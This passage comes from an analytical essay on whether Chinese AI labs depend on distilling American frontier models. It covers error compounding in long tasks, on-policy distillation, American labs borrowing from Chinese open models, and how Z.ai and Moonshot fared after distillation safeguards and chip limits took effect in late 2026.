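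The Zyphra essay also notes that American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor billions of dollars to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. A Chinese lab that trains on Claude's answers gets some of that expertise almost for free. This is perhaps the best argument for the dependence explanation, since investors' money paid for much of the expert work. If Chinese labs had to replace those answers, China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, but hiring them would be slower and cost far more.

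### Errors in long tasks

Imitation works worse as tasks get longer. Suppose that at each step a student has a probability ε of making a mistake its teacher would have avoided, and that one mistake ruins the task. Over T steps:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over ten steps it is under 10%. A student that looks almost as good as its teacher on short questions could therefore fail most long programming jobs.

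The formula overstates the failure rate of real agents, which often notice a failed command and try something else. If the student recovered from nine mistakes in ten, the failure rate over 100 steps would fall to about 10%. But a good teacher makes few of the student's typical mistakes, so its transcripts rarely show how to recover from them. Reinforcement learning lets the student practise on its own mistakes.

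A teacher could instead correct the student's own attempts as the student writes them. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* that this method also weakens as the student's text grows longer. The teacher becomes less confident about what should come next, and its corrections carry less information. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for each token, so a lab can use it properly with an open model but not with Claude.

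In UK AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, which fits this account. But a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern, even if Z.ai had distilled nothing.

### Ideas from China to America

American labs can read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, and some clearly use them. Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model itself but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot's licence allowed this, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would not have. Open models also show their full reasoning, which makes them attractive teachers even when a closed model is stronger. Lambert says the best teacher is often not the strongest model.

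It is harder to tell whether the leading American labs borrow from Chinese ones. Epoch AI says that big labs still follow the published literature, which would include DeepSeek's methods for attention and reinforcement learning. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might be trained on DeepSeek's data, but this is only a rumour. The American labs publish little about how they train their models, so they could be using a good deal of Chinese research without outsiders knowing.

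That would count against the dependence explanation. So far, though, there is good evidence only that smaller American companies borrow from Chinese labs, and there is little sign of a Chinese discovery as important as reasoning models.

### What happened when distillation got harder

By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, which provided a rough test of how much Chinese labs rely on distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, that month. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed that date, and an unnamed source blamed the new safeguards in part. The source said Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year until US limits on overseas computing took effect on 19 November. Those limits could delay the model until 2027.

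On this account, the safeguards set Z.ai back by a month or two at most. The company also released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size.

Moonshot's work slowed too, and it began distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead, according to a Reuters report that Constantin relates. The company seems much more worried about compute. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

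The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few anonymous people and covers only a few months. Moonshot also found substitutes, so nobody has yet seen what happens to a Chinese lab with no American teacher model. But the reports fit the view in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, and worst for independent labs. They also suggest that distillation did help, since a company wouldn't look for new teachers if the old ones had been useless.

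The other evidence is mixed. K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days on one index is too short for simple copying, though lags on broader tests have usually been longer. No Chinese lab has led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is what one might expect if these labs depend on others for direction. A weak version of the dependence explanation still fits these results. Chinese labs do save by using the leaders' discoveries and outputs, but they also do a lot of expensive research that would be unnecessary if the strong version were true.

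### If the leaders spent less

If American labs cut their spending sharply, Chinese labs could almost certainly keep improving their models. They already run their own experiments and reinforcement learning, and they already learn from each other.

How fast Chinese labs would improve if the leaders spent less can only be inferred, because the leaders' spending has only risen since these labs began competing. Chinese labs lag by four to seven months, so they would have about that much of the leaders' progress left to reproduce. After that they would have to do more of the exploring themselves, with far less compute, and would probably slow down, though nobody knows by how much. A Chinese lab might find a cheaper approach that the leaders overlooked. A fall in American demand might also make chips cheaper, though export controls would limit how many Chinese labs could buy.

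A partial cut to American labs' budgets is more likely than a complete stop. By one estimate, OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry, so even with half their present budgets, the American labs together would probably explore more than the Chinese labs. Discoveries would come more slowly, and followers would have more time to catch up with each one. The Chinese labs would then probably get closer to the frontier while improving more slowly than they do now.
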